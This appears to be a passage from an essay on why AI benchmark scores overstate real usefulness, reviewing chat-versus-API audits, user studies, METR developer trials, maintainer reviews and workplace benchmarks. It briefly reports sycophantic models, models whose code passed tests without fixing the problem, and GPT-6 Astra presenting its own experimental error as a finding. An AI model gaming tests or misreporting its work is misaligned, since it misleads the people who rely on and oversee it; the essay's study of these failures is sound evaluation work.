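Some kinds of unevenness don't appear in such an index. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office assignments. Astra was clearly better overall and its analysis had improved, but its work was less well presented. A manager who has to send the work to a client might notice the presentation first. Newer models have since taken the top two places on Epoch's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong,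 2026) tested them on Epoch's own tasks, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Scores and user votes

BenchPress can only predict the columns in its table, and none of them records how much a model helped people. Arena's ratings, which come from users' votes, and GDPval's scores on realistic work assignments come closer than most. Both rise with the common factor in the completed table, so stronger models probably tend to be more popular and better at office work. But most of the values in that table are BenchPress's own predictions, so it is weak evidence of how close the connection is.

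A close link between two benchmarks does not settle the matter either. If one benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with another, and the second has a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness, the first benchmark's correlation with usefulness must lie within

0.9 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.5²))

which means anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83. The first benchmark could be an excellent guide to the second and almost no guide to usefulness.

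Something similar may be true of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-1 is among the five tests from which BenchPress best recovers a model's other scores. Yet *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with Arena ratings and finds that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score was not necessarily more popular with voters. The evidence is a chart, which shows that the two rankings differ but doesn't measure how weak the match is, and the same finding would hold for any imperfect proxy. Low scores may partly explain the mismatch, since a test on which most models score near zero can't reproduce voters' ranking of them.

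A model's score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, can depend heavily on the test setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported 99.9%. According to an article in EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark got the same result with one setup but only 62.7% with its standard harness. Anyone comparing ARC-AGI-3 scores with user votes would first have to decide which score applies to the model people use.

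Other benchmarks match votes much better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite MixEval, which uses existing test questions selected for their resemblance to people's web queries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena's ratings, so stored questions chosen with users in mind can predict votes very well. Even this correlation would be weaker among the leading models alone, because their scores span a narrower range. If they had a fifth of the overall spread, the range-restriction formula used for entrance examinations would reduce 0.96 to about 0.57. And a benchmark that predicted users' preferences perfectly would have given a high score to the flattering GPT-4o, which users in OpenAI's trial preferred.

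## Controlled experiments on the same model in tests and in use

Comparing the scores of many models can't show why a high score doesn't translate into help for users, because the models differ in too many ways. An experiment can keep the model the same and change the conditions. The café owner's use of a model differs from a benchmark in several ways. She uses the chat product instead of the API, it may remember her earlier conversations, and she asks in her own words. She then has to recognise good advice and act on it. Researchers have tested each of these differences.

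### The same questions through the API and the chat product

In the spring of 2026, Wang and colleagues at Stanford sent the same benchmark questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat website. Six of the nine benchmarks were common capability tests, including GSM8K and MMLU, which they cut from 28,659 questions to 858 informative ones. The other three tested social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. Each system answered every question five times through the API and five times through the website.

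To make the two routes comparable, the team opened new accounts, turned off memory and started a new chat for every question. They also switched off web search and other tools. Gemini doesn't allow this, so they told it not to search. They submitted each question by both routes within seconds of each other, in case a company updated its model in between, and scored both sets of answers the same way.

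Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 94% through the API to 75% in the chat product. But GPT 5.3 Instant did slightly better in the chat product on the test of social bias.

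The largest average gap was on sycophancy. In this test, someone describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong, and a second version reverses who behaved badly. A model that takes the writer's side both times is agreeing with whoever asks. The systems avoided this in 79.1% of cases through the API but only 67.2% in the chat products. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 72.6% and 44.2%. The average gap on the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points. A company that responded to the GPT-4o episode by adding a sycophancy test, but ran it only through the API, could therefore measure less sycophancy than its users would encounter.

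The order of the systems also changed between the two routes, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. On AA-Omniscience, the factual test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96 and only one neighbouring pair of systems swapped places. On MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11, and GPT 5.4 Thinking dropped from second place to sixth. This is the restricted-range problem again, since small differences can reorder systems whose scores are so close. Some of the reordering on MMLU would probably also happen between two sets of API runs, and a correlation based on seven systems is imprecise, so the chat product may not account for all of the change.

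Wang and colleagues tested whether hidden system prompts caused the accuracy gap, which seemed likely. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of these prompts to the API requests. The models' answers then varied from run to run about as much as they did in the chat product, but the average accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than the 3.4-point figure.) The public prompts may be incomplete or out of date. The team also varied the settings for randomness and reasoning on two of the benchmarks, but that didn't explain the gap either.

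The audit's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies can confirm that both routes served the same model. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest model in the API, so part of the gap may come from differences between models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google know which model answers by each route and could repeat the comparison without this uncertainty. The audit also tested a stripped-down product with web search off, though many people leave it on and it would probably help with factual questions.

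The paper's claim that switching to the chat product can lower scores as much as going back a full model version is less convincing than its other results. It is based on an average difference of 4.5 points between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, both without extended reasoning, and this average again ignores whether scores rose or fell. The newer model scored 1.3 points lower on average, so going back a version would have raised the average score.

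### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

Two members of the Stanford team had already studied models with memory on. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own account and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API.

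Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and the model's answers to all nine were more varied in people's accounts than through the API. When asked for companies, for example, the model recommended Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in people's accounts. This variety may be good, since people presumably want suggestions that suit them. It is harder to defend on a medical question with one correct answer, and the model gave all four possible answers to one of the two medical questions from MMLU in people's accounts.

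Only four of the 13 prompts were benchmark questions, and the researchers chose those four because the API already gave varying answers to them. The study therefore can't show how much a whole benchmark score would change in people's accounts. To get some idea, the researchers simulated ten users by giving the models either a short profile or some earlier conversations before each of 514 MMLU questions. The scores varied by about 3.7 points, which is the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for the simulated users than in any ordinary run.

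Wang, Ho and Koyejo attribute the differences to personalization. The simulations support this explanation, because they changed only the text the model received before the question. But the later audit found differences between the API and the chat products even with memory off, so personalization is probably only part of the reason the 800 accounts differed from the API.

### When people ask in their own words

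In both of these studies, the model received the exact text of the question. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) instead gave people a question and let them decide what to tell the chatbot. They used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 paid online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers randomly chose which model each person used and whether that person had to try each question themselves before asking the chatbot. Workers earned ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also put every question to each model 50 times with no person involved.

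Many benchmarks require a model to reply with a single letter. Scores in this format differed by 21 percentage points, on average, from the accuracy of people using the same model. When the models could answer freely, the average difference was 10 points, so about half of the gap came from an unnatural answer format, which a developer can easily change.

When the models answered freely on their own, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 points higher than Llama's. When people used them, the gap shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points for those who tried the question themselves first. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated how much the choice between them mattered. Chang and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device if it is only slightly worse in use.

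The conversations help explain why the gap shrank. In one question, a number has been rounded to the nearest hundred to give 500, and the user must pick which of four listed numbers could not have been the original. If the user leaves out the list, the question has no single answer. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern of a benchmark, in which the user repeats the question almost exactly and submits the model's answer.

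The researchers looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest, so people were usually not rejecting good advice. But people using Llama, the weaker model, did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions, and people using GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone on 15%. Some noticed the model's mistakes, and others worded the question in a way that led it to the right answer.

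Developers can avoid the expense of recruiting people by having another language model play the user. Chang and colleagues found that an untrained simulated user made too few mistakes. After they trained it on real conversations, the per-question correlation between its results and real people's results rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o. The correlation reached 0.65 for Llama, but Llama's free-form answers without a user had already given 0.61.

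The study is also somewhat artificial, because few people bring a chatbot multiple-choice questions that someone else assigned them, and online workers with ten cents at stake may put less effort into a prompt than someone with a real problem. The chatbots did help. When people first tried a question alone, they then used the chatbot to correct 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

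### Members of the public with a medical problem

The people in ChatBench had no other source of help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) compared chatbots with whatever people would otherwise use at home, and found no benefit from the chatbots. The trial's data come from August to October 2024. Andrew Bean also led the audit of 445 benchmarks.

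Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group, whose members mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

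When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

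A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, which is well below what the models managed alone. People's final answers included one even less often. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though people added more symptoms later in seven of those. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

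Even when the right condition came up, people often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones. The 94.9% figure may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because an answer needed only one correct condition to count. That favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The difference between the models alone and their users was smaller, roughly 13 points, for the choice of action, which matters more to a patient's health.

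Bean and colleagues also checked whether ordinary tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical examination questions. A model could score above 80% on the questions for a scenario while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time, and the two results were largely uncorrelated across scenarios. Simulated patients predicted the results no better. They chose correctly 57.3% of the time and varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong.

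These comparisons show that a good MedQA score doesn't identify the scenarios in which people will struggle. They are weaker evidence of whether MedQA ranks models correctly, because the trial included only three models. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a problem and didn't have to make a real decision about going to hospital. A frightened patient might describe the pain more carefully than they did, or less carefully.

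### Experienced programmers and their belief that AI made them faster

Programmers usually know their projects well and can check what a model writes, so they might avoid many of the problems in the medical trial. The evaluation group METR tested this in the first half of 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards.

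Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they were free to use other tools or none. They recorded their screens and reported their time, for which METR paid $150 an hour. In total they completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. METR measured

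change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each job to be. The result was +19%, so the developers were slower with AI. The confidence interval was wide, from +2% to +39%.

Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a job that takes 120 minutes without AI, that means they expected about 91 minutes with AI and later estimated 96, while the measured average implies 143. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

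The developers' forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which jobs would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to see because nobody does the same job both with and without AI and compares the times. Some developers also said that AI made the work less effortful, and easier work may feel faster. METR found only mixed evidence for this explanation.

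If it is right, AI may still have been useful to these developers in ways other than saving time, and many of them kept using Cursor. But asking them would have misled a manager who wanted the work finished sooner. The same caution applies to an expert tester who reports that a new model saves time. It applies less to one who says that a model is fawning, since that judgement doesn't require the tester to imagine how the work would have gone without the model.

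The screen recordings suggest that developers using AI lost time to writing prompts, waiting and checking the results, though they spent less time writing code and searching for information. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and said the models lacked information about the unwritten rules of their projects. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them. It warned that people working on small, new or unfamiliar projects might well be faster with AI.

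The trial is only indirect evidence about benchmarks. METR did not score the models on the same 246 jobs, so nobody can say how far the result fell short of a particular score. It does show that models with strong coding scores saved no time for at least one group of experts.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant wrote that they held back some important or daunting tasks rather than risk having to do them without AI. They also thought anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

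### What METR found later

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment, and both of that participant's points mattered. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI now seemed to save time, but that the experiment no longer measured this reliably. The new data covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

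Developers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of them were withholding tasks they didn't want to do without it, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made their time hard to measure. METR thinks the real time saving was probably larger than its estimates but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

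*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the experiment, supports this view. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. If developers were more likely to withhold such tasks, the experiment would underestimate AI's benefit. The reanalysis also suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they had earlier misjudged its overall effect.

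Surveys give much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported being three times as fast but, depending on the question, only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team. Both can be true if AI speeds up work that matters little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the project hardly needed one. METR doubts that the gains were as large as reported, partly because of its own earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

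METR's newest experiment gave every participant a model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

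This is a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, so the figure may not apply to other work. The design is still well suited to deciding whether to release a new version of a model. A company could randomly assign people with the same task to the old or new version, and would learn more about usefulness than from another benchmark. It wouldn't need a group working without AI, because it is only choosing between the two versions.

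METR has also studied a whole company, Anthropic, though not in a controlled experiment. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

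Even when AI tools save programmers time, this may not benefit customers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck because reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

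### Where help was lost, and what may have changed

The experiments used models of very different ages, which affects how far their results still apply.

| Step from score to benefit | Experiment | Models |
|---|---|---|
| From the API to the chat product | Wang and colleagues | GPT 5.3 and 5.4, Claude 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash |
| From a new chat to a person's own account | Wang, Ho and Koyejo | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
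| From the exact question to a person's own words | Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8b |
| From a person's words to the model, and from its advice to a decision | Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ |
| From AI assistance to time saved | Becker and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |

The 19% slowdown that METR measured among programmers in early 2025 is the result that newer models have most clearly made out of date. By early 2026, METR thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI than they had a year before, and models have improved a great deal since.

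The systems in the Stanford audit all scored above 90% on MMLU, so today's leading models could not show the 25-point gap found in ChatBench. But people probably still leave out half of the question when they ask a model, and a harder benchmark could exaggerate the differences between newer models in the same way.

It is harder to predict how the medical trial would turn out with newer models. Developers can train a model to ask about missing symptoms and give one clear recommendation, which could close much of the gap found in 2024 between how well the models did alone and how well people did using them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would do better. A higher MedQA score would not settle the question, because the models in the trial already had enough medical knowledge to do far better than their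 users did.

The Stanford figures are recent, but they may change with every update to a chat product, so a company would have to measure the gap again for each release.

The developers' misjudgement of their own speed depends less on the model, because it reflects how well people can compare the work they did with work they didn't do. The evidence for it also comes from just 16 people. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of no other study that had compared people's estimates of how much AI sped them up with measurements on the same tasks. Developers may judge better now that they have more experience with AI, or the tools may have improved enough to make their old estimates roughly right.

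## Field tests on real work

Developers may misjudge how much time a model saves them, but they should be better at judging whether its code is fit to use, which people who run software projects do routinely. Several recent evaluations ask such people to review a model's work or to write down in advance what acceptable work must contain. Others apply the same idea to office and research work.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

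Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the official code. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from such projects but uses automatic tests, some of them faulty, to judge solutions. METR (2026) instead asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 changes by five AI models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

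Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best a model could be expected to do:

adjusted rate = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted would therefore get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the models' adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores (standard error 2.7 points). METR's averages imply that about 58% of the AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for their strictness with human code.

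The adjustment depends on just 47 human repairs. Sampling error alone could put the true acceptance rate for such repairs anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but METR's standard error leaves out this sampling error and so understates how uncertain the gap's size is.

Maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other changes broke something else in the project, or passed the tests without solving the original problem. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers also found more cases in which it had passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 then improved very little on the share of changes accepted, but its failures were milder. Many changes that would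 previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems, and a count of accepted changes would have missed most of that progress.

The maintainers may also have ranked the models differently from the tests. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same number of changes pass the tests, 61 and 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5 had a longer horizon than Claude Opus 4 by the automatic tests (39 minutes against 35), but a shorter one by the maintainers' decisions (2 minutes against 4). METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so the reversal is only weak evidence. It is more confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizons. Claude Sonnet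 4.5's, for example, was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 by the maintainers' decisions.

METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. Clearer instructions about a project's conventions might have prevented many of the rejections. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the old human repairs. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models are now well behind the best ones, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate for a current model.

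### A benchmark with the maintainers' standard written in

A review like METR's has to be repeated for every new model. The software company Cognition has tried to avoid this by turning the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading uses hidden tests and a rubric, a list of criteria the maintainer wrote for that task. Nobody has to read every solution, so the benchmark can compare many models by the same criteria. But a rubric can only penalize faults its author thought of, whereas METR's maintainers could object to anything they saw.

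The second version appeared in October 2026. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts its tasks with one from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line. The Terminal-Bench task is to write a faster version of part of a Python library. The prompt lists which features to leave out, describes awkward inputs and requires the new version to be at least 5,000 times as fast in a hidden test. Few people give a colleague such complete instructions, and FrontierCode's prompts are deliberately less complete. A prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a model that repairs only the first has not been thorough enough. Other criteria check whether the model reuses the project's existing code and writes tests that would catch a mistake.

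A solution's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. That score doesn't measure how many of the model's changes maintainers would merge. One model could score about 49% by getting full marks on 49% of the tasks and zero on the rest. Another could do so by meeting every blocking criterion on 70% of the tasks and scoring 70% on those. A programmer might prefer the second model, whose work would need more small repairs but would less often be worthless.

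Small leads on this benchmark are hard to interpret. Cognition scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% in October and 47.3% a month later. That 1.8-point change, for a model with the same name, is as large as Fable 5.2's lead over the later score.

Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own models for them, so it has an interest in how the benchmark turns out. In the October results, its model SWE-2 fell from third of eight on the previous version, with 50.0%, to sixth on the new one, with 23.9%. In November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reported 41.3% for the model's successor. SWE-2.1 is based on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and scored more than twice as high on FrontierCode as Moonshot's own update, Kimi K3.1 (19.9%). On Terminal-Bench 4.1, however, Kimi K3.1 led by 59.7 to 50.0.

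Cognition may have taught its model the habits that maintainers want, which would benefit its customers, or it may have fitted the model too closely to its own rubrics. SWE-2.1's gains over SWE-2 were even larger on Terminal-Bench and two other tests, which counts against the second explanation. Maintainers who had no part in the benchmark could settle the question by reviewing the model's changes blind, as in METR's study.

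### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Software projects already keep a public record of the code they accept, but there is rarely a similar record for office work, so Epoch AI tested models on its own work. In a trial it published in February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho picked tasks from his job and gave them to the best AI agents then available. The agents failed every task. Epoch has since built a larger collection, the Epoch Automation Reports, from work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the result by the criteria it would apply to an employee.

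*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. If a member of staff had submitted any of the models' work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The models were not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met mostly the easier criteria.

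One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and write up the findings. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the tested models could do, when it could have noticed the problem, raised the limit and repeated those runs.

An example with invented numbers shows how badly such a mistake can mislead. Suppose the experiment compares two models that each get 80% of questions right when they can finish their answers. One writes at length and hits the length limit on 40% of its questions, while the other does so on 4%, for 22% overall. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the first scores 48% and the second about 77%. Even if everything else in the report were correct, a researcher who believed it would conclude that the second model is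 much more capable, when the only real difference is how much each one writes.

The mistake is easy to correct once found, but to find it a reader has to ask why so many runs failed and look at the records. That takes about as much knowledge as designing the experiment properly, so a less experienced colleague might well have passed the report on without noticing it.

Other failures were obvious at a glance. Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in its house style and supplied many examples, but the model's chart was cluttered with far too much information. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one from the same assignment. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to infer a standard from examples.

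When Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, none met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index may still have ranked the models correctly, since the two that led the October tests were also among the strongest on the index. But an employer can't tell from a correct ranking whether any of the models is good enough to work without supervision.

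Another reason no model meets the standard is how Epoch maintains the collection. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The charting task is still good evidence of usefulness, because the people who set the standard changed how they work.

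### GDPval's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval instead tests whether a model's finished work is as good as a professional's, so no one has to define an acceptable standard. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the assignments, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. A mechanical engineer, for instance, might have to design a test bench for a cable-winding system and deliver a 3D model and a slide presentation. According to Gizmodo, experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with the human's without knowing which is which, and judge each piece better than, as good as or worse than the other. GDPval has 30 assignments for each of 44 occupations, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

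In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Experts rated its work at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported roughly 74% for the best model. In Mercor's tests on the public assignments, Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6%, although Mercor's scoring may differ from OpenAI's.

These percentages count ties in the model's favour, so a model that was only as good as the humans would score above 50%. If experts preferred the model's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, preferred the human's in 40 and called 20 a tie, the model would score 60%. At 74% the model is probably ahead in most comparisons, unless there were many ties. The score also doesn't show how bad the losses were, so a presentation with a slightly dull layout and one with an invented safety figure both count as one loss.

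Comparing a model with people has an advantage over using an absolute standard because it shows whether people meet that standard themselves. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human repairs they saw, so a model that falls short of a reviewer's standard may only be doing what many competent people do. The rubric for an Epoch employee could also set a higher standard than busy staff usually meet.

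Models can match professionals on most GDPval assignments, but none can meet Epoch's standard. Much of the difference is probably that GDPval assignments come with a complete brief and all the source files, so the professional doesn't have to find out what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expected progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but considered the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

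Another benchmark in their review, the Remote Labor Index, shows how much results on "real work" depend on the kind of work tested. It consists of whole projects, mostly from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes its measure as the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's, which is very close to GDPval's measure. The two benchmarks appeared within weeks of each other in 2025, but the best AI agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, against 47.6% on GDPval. Newer models do substantially better on the freelance projects.

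Researchers also disagree about which occupations to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They argue that the best models aren't worth their price in many jobs, so their benchmark covers 11 fields, such as chip design and law, where they expect those models to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in November with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. With 206 tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Their choice of fields suits a company that wants to track the most advanced models. GDPval's range of ordinary occupations is probably closer to the needs of the café owner, whose bank wants two readable pages.

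### The cost of checking and fixing

A piece of work that isn't good enough to use may still save time if someone can repair it quickly. Suppose c is the time it takes to check the model's work, p is the chance that it is usable, and r is the time needed to put unusable work right. Then, on average,

time with AI = c + (1 − p) × r

Suppose a person can write a report in 120 minutes and has to rewrite any bad AI report from scratch. An older model produces a usable report half the time, and its mistakes are obvious enough to find in 20 minutes, so the average time is 20 + 0.5 × 120, or 80 minutes. A newer model produces a usable report 65% of the time, but its mistakes are so hard to spot that checking takes an hour, and the average is 60 + 0.35 × 120, or 102 minutes. The newer model is more accurate but saves less than half as much time. If its bad reports took only 15 minutes to repair,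 however, the average would fall to about 65 minutes and the newer model would be the better choice.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes become harder to see as models improve. The Decoder reported on a benchmark of 91 knowledge-work tasks on which weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable output. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that a reader would notice only by combining several sources. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is a failure of the second kind.

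It is less clear how long such work takes to repair. METR's maintainers estimated how close each change was to one they would merge. Even when METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way there, the models' adjusted rates were only about half their scores from the automatic tests. Many of the rejected changes therefore needed more than minor fixes. METR thinks this makes the slowdown in its speed trial slightly less surprising, given that models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

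### How close these tests come to use

All of these are still offline evaluations, since no customer or colleague is waiting for the result. Their results differ so much from those of ordinary benchmarks because the assignments are less fully specified and people who know how they would use the work set the standard. A company that found its maths and coding scores misleading could therefore keep testing offline, but with tests closer to the way people use the product.

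Field tests take a lot of expert time. At 40 hours each, 100 FrontierCode tasks take 4,000 hours to prepare, or about two years of full-time work for one person. METR's four maintainers covered only three projects. Epoch's results depend on one small research organization's work and its preferences in charts, so a law firm or a hospital would have to write its own tasks. With so few tasks, evaluators can't reliably detect a small decline between two versions of a model from the average score, but an engineer can learn a lot by reading the failures one at a time.

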